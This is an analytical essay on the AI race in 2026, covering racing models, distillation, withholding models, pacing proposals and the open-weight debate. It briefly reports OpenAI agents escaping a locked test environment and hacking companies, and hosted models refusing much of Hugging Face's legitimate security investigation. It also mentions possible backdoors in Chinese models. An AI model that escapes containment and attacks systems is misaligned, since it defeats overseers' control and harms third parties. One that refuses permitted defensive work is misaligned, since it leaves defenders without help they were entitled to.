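There is good evidence for the first premise. OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of the same discoveries within weeks of each other, and the best Chinese models seem to be four to nine months behind. But those rivals had a leader to learn from. Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies it accuses of copying owe much of their progress to American models. To the extent that this is true, they would have taken longer without those models, which weakens the first premise. If only Anthropic had been absent, the delay might have been shorter, because the Chinese companies could have copied another American developer.

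The second premise depends on who the rival is. A repressive state would probably use a better model for surveillance, and DeepSeek's safeguards were far weaker than American ones when CAISI tested them in 2025. The case against other American companies is less clear. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The argument therefore supports staying ahead of China more than it supports staying ahead of OpenAI.

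On the third premise, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The lead in chips is large, but so far it has kept American models only months ahead. A rival that stole the best model's weights would immediately close much of that gap, so a company that can't protect its weights from states may be helping a rival when it builds a better model.

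The fourth premise is the hardest to test because it concerns future behaviour. Some evidence suggests that a leading company can improve its competitors' practices. Anthropic (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said he had asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. The recruiting example is his own account, but the safety frameworks are public.

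A leader may also use its advantage to increase national power rather than to improve safeguards. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cited reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Supporters may think this work protects democracies.

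The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gave them probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 30% confident that all four are true.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this kind of competition mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a safety level of 0.4 means a 60% chance.

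The model also includes enmity, which measures how much each team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If its enmity is 0, it values another team's safe victory as much as its own, while at 1 it considers another team's victory as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could overtake it only by reducing its own safety level below 0.25, and its prospects would then be worth less than 0.25. If the second team stays behind, there is a 50% chance that the leader wins safely, which the second team values at 0.5. Its prospects are then worth 0.25, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful,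 the second team would do better by taking fewer precautions and overtaking it.

The table shows the average chance of disaster when the teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

The model supports part of the developers' argument, since a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions. But their second premise, that a rival's victory would be terrible, can make the race more dangerous. If each side believes this about the other, enmity is high, and the leader needs a larger lead to be equally safe. Adding teams also makes the race riskier, because the gap between the best two is usually smaller. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

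All the teams in the model have the same motives, so it can't show how much an unusually careful company would help. It also treats each team's capability as fixed, but a leader may raise its rivals' capabilities, which reduces its own lead and leaves it less room for precautions.

### How a leader speeds up its rivals

Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that its work may help other developers build powerful models faster. Those developers may distil Anthropic's models, obtain leaked ideas, or work out how to improve their own models by studying what Anthropic's can do. Anthropic's commercial success may also attract investment to the whole field, and by reserving chips it may encourage suppliers to make more. According to thezvi, the August report covered similar ground and added that other developers use Claude for their own AI research. thezvi thought Anthropic had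 left out the tendency of companies to push harder when they are behind, and saw this as having a large impact on OpenAI.

Some of these effects help certain rivals more than others. Copying has helped Chinese companies, while extra investment probably helps American competitors more, because export controls limit how many of the additional chips China can buy. Proof that something is possible helps every rival, even those that never use the model. Once a company announces that its model can break into every major web browser, its competitors know that the work is worth funding.

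Withholding a model from customers therefore stops them from copying it but doesn't stop the other effects. A company could avoid some of those by keeping the model secret, but then the public and governments would have no warning of what was coming.

Whether a careful company does more good than harm by staying ahead depends largely on how defenders use the time before a rival catches up. Suppose the rival would need 24 months to build a dangerous hacking model if the company stopped. If the company continues, it has such a model after 12 months and the rival has one after 18. The rival gets its model six months sooner than if the company had stopped, but defenders can use the company's model for six months before then.

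| Effect of the model on the speed of repairs | Repair work done before the rival has its model |
|---|---|
| Company stops, so defenders have no such model | 24 months' worth |
| 1.5 times as fast | 21 months' worth |
| Twice as fast | 24 months' worth |
| Four times as fast | 36 months' worth |

The company helps in this example only if its model more than doubles the speed of repairs and defenders get to use it. If the company used its lead only to sell more subscriptions, it would have made the danger arrive sooner. The case for leading is weaker for biological weapons because defences against them take longer to build.

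### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

Anthropic gave reasons why faster AI development might increase or reduce overall risk. It might increase risk by giving researchers less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, developers less time to improve their safeguards, and governments less time to regulate.

On the other hand, Anthropic thought faster development might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. People might also build very advanced AI with something like today's training methods, which Anthropic considered less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. Very advanced AI might also arrive before chips are extremely plentiful. An abundance of chips at that point could make capabilities jump even faster and concentrate power further.

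Two of these reasons conflict with the ways Anthropic says it may help others. Faster development preserves a lead only if rivals don't speed up equally, so copying and leaked ideas weaken the first reason. The reason about chips is weaker if Anthropic's orders lead suppliers to make more chips. The effect on training methods could still favour speed, but that argument depends on a guess about what would replace today's methods.

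Anthropic concluded in February that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying at the frontier let it do beneficial things it otherwise could not. Its examples included developing safeguards that others could adopt, publishing what it learned about dangerous capabilities and advising policymakers. It called its effect on other developers a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" and did not quantify the costs or benefits. The August report reached the same conclusion.

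thezvi replied that Anthropic "cannot be objective about this". If the test came out the other way, the company would have to give up most of its business, and the people applying the test would lose a lot of money. thezvi still saw merit in both sides and thought much depended on how Anthropic would act in future.

Outside review can reduce this problem. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small. METR later reviewed the August version and agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic's first conclusion may have been correct even though the argument for it was poor. Nobody outside the company seems to have reviewed the cost-benefit test in the same way.

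It would also help to know what result would make Anthropic stop. The company wrote that it did not want to preserve its position "at all costs", and Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Neither statement gives a measurable condition. A stated limit, such as a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe or a minimum lead over less careful rivals, would let outsiders check whether the company was applying the test.

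### Decisions to hold a model back

A developer can stay ahead without selling its best model to everyone. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company began using an early version internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage its systems. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic chose to give access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work, although its safety policy did not require this restriction.

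The restriction gave those organisations time to fix flaws before hostile groups had a similar model. The head start was at most about seven months, because Zhipu's open-weight model had similar hacking abilities by November. If developers fixed half of the remaining flaws every three months, as in the earlier example, about 20 of every 100 would be left after seven months. Nobody has published a count of the flaws the partners fixed that they would otherwise have missed.

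By restricting access to the model, Anthropic gave up sales and left organisations outside the programme unable to use it to protect themselves. The restriction also partly failed, because contractors used the model without permission for about two weeks.

Model 2 is a less clear example of restraint. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. The company may therefore have given up little by withholding it. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On a broader measure of capability, it was only about a month of progress ahead.

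Withholding Model 2 protects Anthropic's lead because customers without access can't copy it, but it also makes theft more attractive. Anthropic still uses the model heavily for its own research, so the decision doesn't slow the company down and may even widen the gap between what it has and what outsiders know about. An analyst quoted by Axios worried that if other companies slowed down and Anthropic did not, it would be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

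OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. The delay gave OpenAI more time for testing soon after its agents' July break-ins, which had already led it to pause some training, but it also gave competitors a chance to win customers. The delay seems to have done little lasting harm to OpenAI's competitive position. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026). OpenAI might have ranked first without the delay.

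Governments can restrict access too. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Such an order excludes honest users in allied countries but does less to stop distillers, who were already using fraudulent accounts.

### Proposals to slow down together

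A company that slows down alone may lose customers and influence to a less careful competitor. If every company reasons this way, they all race, even if each would prefer that they all slowed down. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. After OpenAI's July incident, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

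On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei and of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) stressed that the letter asked for ways to coordinate later, not for a slowdown now.

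The letter therefore doesn't ask anyone to give up a lead before there is a way to check that others are slowing down too. Its approach to outside rivals is to try to include them in an international effort, but it leaves open what the participants should do if a country with enough chips refuses to join.

In September, Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His November essay outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones.

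Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November until at least January. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. This security work is a benefit of slowing down, and it also makes theft less likely.

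The 14-day wait would slow AI development only slightly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, instead of stopping, while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if AI needed six more generations of Claude models to reach a critical level, the waits would total only 84 days.

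The actual delay would be shorter still, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays progress by about five days, because the work done during the wait would have taken about nine days with the new model. On the same assumption, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays progress by 20 to 30 days.

By these figures, the proposal's longer wait would set American companies back two to three months a year, assuming three new models annually. If Chinese developers did not slow down, they would close a four-month gap in 16 to 24 months and a nine-month gap in three to four and a half years. They would probably need longer, because they would have fewer new American models to copy.

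Amodei wants to protect the lead by keeping export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. In June, he had also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These measures could slow a rival that refuses to cooperate, but they may also make it less willing to agree. In June, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. Amodei has since welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a start, but it would not limit development.

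AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that starting with regulation at home might be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. Starting at home is quicker because one government can act alone, but each month of delay then reduces the lead. An international agreement could preserve the lead only if each side could verify that the other was complying.

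Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposed that companies set their own speed limits, with an exception if the limit would make them fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The exception protects a careful company from a reckless one. But it has the same weakness as the competitor clauses in older safety policies, because the company that wants to speed up would judge whether its competitor was reckless.

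### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to both the proposals and the people making them. In September, he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He has since called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). In regulatory capture, companies get rules that protect them from competition instead of protecting the public.

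Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, and Anthropic did so when it postponed its next training run. But one company can't make the others follow. Amodei pointed out that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

Critics who want regulation share some of the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic wanted to set the pace of a race it was winning, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He also argued that bank supervisors, whom Amodei had cited as a precedent for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. His objection therefore supports stronger public control, unlike Sacks's, which supports rejecting the plan. The November plan partly meets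 Karpf's objection because it would let the government block training or releases.

Whether the rules would protect large companies depends on whom the rules cover. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. If the law applied only to developers of the most capable models, most small companies would never pay for an audit. They would be at a disadvantage only when they tried to catch up with the leaders.

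Sacks is concerned with rival companies that the rules might shut out, while Amodei is mainly concerned with China. Rules that kept new American developers out of the race could make it safer, if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right that fewer teams mean less risk. But the rules would also leave more power with the companies that asked for them, and would not bind developers in China.

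## Why some call the risk speculative and others serious

Few people in this debate think it would be harmless for a rival to get a powerful model. Those who call the risk speculative mostly mean that nobody has yet seen a disaster caused this way, or that limits on access would have major drawbacks and prevent little harm. Others call the risk serious, mostly meaning that a single disaster could be enormous and that clear evidence might not come until one happens.

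### The case that the danger is already here

In a statement on open-weight models that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei said his main fear was that an authoritarian government would build better models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and its Ministry of State Security. Outsiders could not test such a model, so on this view a lack of public evidence does little to show that the risk is small.

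He also fears that someone will use a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to hurry Covid-19 vaccines into use.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also treated the danger as present in their September advisory on distillation.

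Amodei's fear about biology is still partly a forecast. The randomised trial with novices found no significant benefit from AI, though it used models from mid-2025. He wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model before release, so he isn't asking people to take the forecast on trust.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known sceptics. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that AI will change the economy slowly, because companies need time to build products and reorganise their work. Misuse could come sooner, because, as they wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, an attacker doesn't have to wait for any of this. They agree that AI poses misuse risks and mainly dispute what governments should do about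 them.

They argue that governments can't contain AI as they have tried to contain nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI doesn't depend on any ingredient that scarce, since the main techniques are well known and a rival state can match the best models within months. To keep a dangerous ability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps eventually where researchers may work. Each new model would renew the pressure for more control.

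Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand an attack and recover from it. Their main example is the fuzzer, a program that finds flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years, and anyone can download one, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. For biology, the essay recommends measures that work whichever model an attacker has: screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI.

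The two don't expect an easy transition. They recall that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

To compare delay with resilience, suppose attacks using a new hacking ability will do $50 million of damage a month once criminals have it. Controls that keep it from them for five months prevent $250 million of damage. A defence programme that takes a year to set up and then stops 40% of the damage prevents $20 million a month, so it needs about another year to match the controls. After that it continues to prevent damage, while the controls do not. A government could do both, and the controls would still prevent $250 million of damage.

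The comparison changes if defence takes much longer. If an effective defence against new viruses takes five years to build, a five-month delay cuts exposure from 60 months to 55. Amodei's point about biology therefore weakens the case for relying on short delays as well as on resilience. He seems to recognise this, since he wrote that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thought China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing biological weapons.

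Resilience also depends on government action. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs money and cooperation from many more agencies than a ban does, and that the US government has a poor record on this. If that record doesn't improve, a country that gave up on controls could end up with neither controls nor resilience. They reply that controls could fail all at once if someone found a much cheaper way to train models, and that the damage would then be worse in a country that had relied on them.

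### The case against concentrated control

Defenders of open-weight models think it is more dangerous for a few companies and governments to control AI than for a rival to gain access to a powerful model. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in July that a world with a single model would have a single point of failure and be very fragile, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026). Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argued that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power while doing little about the weaknesses in computer systems that make AI-enabled attacks so dangerous.

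Two events in the summer of 2026 support them. The first was the Commerce Department's 12 June order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats explain that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The department did not fully lift the restrictions until 30 June, and every customer who relied on the models lost them for at least two weeks.

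The other event was in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to the senators, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the leading American models refused too much of the work. A defender with its own copy of a model doesn't face such refusals.

These events are good evidence that depending on hosted models has drawbacks, but weaker evidence that publishing the strongest models would make people safer, because attackers could download them too. A developer could also help defenders by giving trusted organisations access with fewer refusals, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

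### The charge that developers understate the threat from states

Other critics think the companies that warn about rivals still don't worry enough about states. thezvi, for example, objected that Anthropic's August report excluded the most capable state attackers from its security standard and underestimated how likely states are to attempt new weapons. The strongest version of this argument is that the rivals a company can't stop also have the most chips, the best specialists and the greatest ability to keep a theft secret. A company may be right that no developer can keep these rivals out, but that increases the expected harm.

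Anthropic could fairly reply that it disclosed the exclusion, and that limiting what its security covers doesn't mean claiming that states are harmless. Its estimate for new weapons did include well-resourced parties. The critics therefore have a stronger case against the numbers Anthropic chose than against its honesty about them.

### The open letters of summer 2026

These positions clashed publicly after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot on 22 July of distilling Fable 5 to build the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and there were reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

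Nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, replied the same day by asking President Trump for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). They argued that banning downloads would not stop the models from spreading and would only make American start-ups less competitive.

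Larger companies followed on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The original version, published by NVIDIA, had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir and the French developer Mistral. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

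The signatories compared open-weight models to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. They acknowledged that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but thought a ban was the wrong response. Amodei's 27 July statement was partly an answer to them.

| What the signatories claimed | What Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| Open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control | Agreed, though he thought they helped competition "at least for some use cases" |
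| Outside researchers can find faults in open models and develop safeguards | Doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
| Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Thought it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more |
| The law should target unlawful copying without restricting distillation in general | Agreed, and wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation |
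| Governments should avoid premature restrictions on open models | Opposed a ban on open-weight models as a category, but wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models |

They agreed on more than the public argument suggested. Amodei also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A criminal group could still download the model, so the ban would barely change what the group could do.

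They could come into real conflict over mandatory testing. Suppose a tester finds that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If the developer hosts the model, it can add filters and have the model tested again. If it plans to publish the weights, filters won't help, so it has to train the dangerous knowledge out of the model or not publish it. A testing rule could therefore work as a ban on some open-weight models even if the people who wrote it opposed a general ban. Amodei thought new training methods might make open-weight models safer, and wanted to use tests to determine whether they had.

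thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, was blunter about this conflict. No law can let anyone publish any open model they like and also deal with catastrophic risks. thezvi also rejected the comparison with open-source software. Programmers can read source code and repair a fault they find, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. This is a good objection to the claim that openness makes models safer by itself. It doesn't answer the signatories' point that defenders need capable models.

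Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was more worried about companies that use Chinese models. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 29 July, Cotton (2026) cited an estimate that nearly 80% of US start-ups build applications on Chinese models. He warned that the models might contain backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let an outsider in, and that audits offer only limited assurance. He asked for strict chip controls, a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models, and support for American open-weight models.

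A backdoor in a Chinese model is a different harm from a rival's use of an American one. Keeping American weights secure would not protect against a backdoor, but banning contractors from using Chinese models might. Someone can therefore consistently support Cotton's ban and doubt that a general ban would reduce misuse. Remler (2026) also took a middle position in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, arguing that the United States should neither ban advanced Chinese models nor ignore their risks.

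In a letter to six senior officials on 3 August, the five Democratic senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns in June, but objected that its unpredictable decisions gave companies a reason to switch to Chinese models. As evidence, they noted that the share price of one Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the June order. Investors may have had other reasons to buy the shares, so this is much weaker evidence than Hugging Face's experience. The senators asked for public standards, a way for companies to appeal and a reply within 30 days.

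In August, after the letters, Sacks called the idea of a federal AI regulator "a DMV for AI", according to Fortune (2026), referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and a disadvantage against China, which he said would not adopt the same limits. The waits would depend on how many models the rule covered, and Amodei favoured exempting less capable ones.

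### What happened after GPT-2 and LLaMA

Sceptics often point to similar warnings in the past. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but at first published only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

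Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, two recent graduates had built and published a similar one, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, although its research partners had found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. No major harm from GPT-2 has come to light since. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model can't be the main reason, because anyone could have used it from November 2019.

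The next well-known case was an actual leak. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta warning of fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, that July.

Other people quickly built on the leaked models. In March 2023, Stanford researchers, who had access to LLaMA, spent less than $600 fine-tuning its smallest version on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, and found that it behaved much like the OpenAI model on simple instructions. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. People had feared this kind of use, but there is no public sign that Llama gave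 the army much it could not have got from a Chinese model, and no known major attack depended on the leaked weights.

The US government concluded that it didn't need to restrict open-source AI "for now at least", O'Brien reported in July 2024 (*White House says there’s no need to restrict ‘open source’ AI*).

Both cases are evidence against the idea that any widely available language model will soon cause a disaster. GPT-2 also supports the sceptics' claim that withholding a model causes only months of delay, and it shows that a developer can misjudge what limits misuse. OpenAI worried that false text would become cheaper to write, but propagandists struggle more to find an audience, as the French company with some 70 fake news sites discovered.

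How much a harmless outcome should reassure an assessor depends on what the warning predicted. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance to the theory that each release of a strong language model has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If the theory is true, two releases have a 36% chance of both being harmless. After two harmless releases, the assessor should lower the 50% to about 26%. But suppose the theory is instead that only models able to carry out a cyberattack are dangerous. That theory predicts no disaster from GPT-2 or LLaMA, so their harmless releases give the assessor no reason to change the 50%.

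GPT-2 could barely keep a story consistent for a page, and neither model could break into a well-defended network, so their record is weak evidence about current models. Zhipu's newest open-weight model is good at hacking, which makes it a much better test. If the number and severity of break-ins hardly change in the year after its release, that should count heavily in the sceptics' favour on hacking. It would still be weak evidence about biology, where attacks are rare and take longer to prepare.

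Kapoor and Narayanan also cite an older case, in which the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The government had underestimated the technology's benefits. But encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so fuzzers are the closer comparison.

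### Where the camps disagree

The table shows each camp's view of the main steps in the assessment. Not everyone in a camp agrees on every step.

| Step | Rival access is a present danger | Resilience does more than limits | Concentrated control is the larger risk | Developers understate the threat from states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of access | High unless governments act on chips and distillation | High whatever governments do | Attackers can breach closed models too | High, because no developer can stop a determined state |
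| Lag | A few months, and worth protecting | A few months at most, so a poor thing to rely on | Short, and bans would push users towards Chinese models | About six months for Kimi K3, and more for a stolen unreleased model |
| Intent | Authoritarian states want military power and control of their people | Some people will attack, so society should prepare | Most users are honest and shouldn't lose access because of a few | States are likelier to attempt new weapons than developers assume |
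| Size of harm | Possibly catastrophic, above all in biology | Real, but attackers face many other obstacles | Serious, but so is the harm from relying on a few providers | Larger than developers' published estimates |
| Value of defence | Low in biology, where attackers may move much faster | High if governments invest in it | High if defenders have equally capable models | Openness does little to make frontier models safer |

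The two sides disagree least about the length of the lag. Amodei wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers "to within a few months" of American ones, and Kapoor and Narayanan also put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months. They draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much those months matter. Amodei thinks they could decide who gains a lasting military advantage, while Kapoor and Narayanan see them as a short period in which to prepare for a capability that everyone will soon have.

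Knowing whether the leader's advantage grows over time, and how fast defenders can act in each field, would help more than better measurements of the lag, which won't end the argument. A person could reasonably side with Kapoor and Narayanan on hacking, where developers can fix software in weeks, and with Amodei on biology.

The camps also disagree about how long chip controls can preserve a lead. Amodei argued that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, but *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argued that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argued that the controls could still work if governments applied them at the right points. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the lead with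 far fewer chips, so the controls may keep a rival from overtaking the leader but not from reaching a particular dangerous capability.

### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios reported that its planned share sale could value it at a trillion dollars. Cheap open-weight models take customers from it, and Anthropic says Chinese companies have copied its products. The Next Web called its position coherent, since a company can sell access to a model without wanting anyone to publish the weights, but very convenient.

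The signatories of the open letter had their own interests. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Both gain if models become cheap, because customers then have more to spend on chips and computing. The start-ups save money by using Chinese models. The letter also asked the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, which would directly help some signatories.

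OpenAI's and Google's motives are harder to judge because they sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. They may have signed sincerely, or they may have seen signing as an easy way to please customers and officials, as thezvi suspected. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, indicated that he opposed a ban but did not say so directly. Fortune (2026) reported that he had given $26 million in January to a political fund that supports President Trump, so he had reasons to avoid an open quarrel with the administration.

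Politicians and commentators also have something to gain. Cotton can win support from voters who distrust China, and the five Democrats can embarrass a Republican administration. Kapoor and Narayanan have built their reputations partly on the view that AI is a normal technology, and thezvi has a large readership for warnings that it isn't.

Nearly everyone in the dispute has a motive for their position, so motives don't show who is right. They don't reliably predict positions either. A ban on Chinese models would probably bring Anthropic more customers, yet Amodei opposed one. People with a stake in the outcome also tend to have relevant expertise. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both signed the letter, sell protection against hackers and know a great deal about what defenders need.

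The interests behind a claim matter more when only the interested party can see the evidence. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts or a start-up's claim that a ban would ruin it, so an assessor should give those claims less weight until someone independent has seen the records. It makes little difference who raises a point about how long a vaccine takes to develop or whether criminals can still download a banned model, because anyone can check it.
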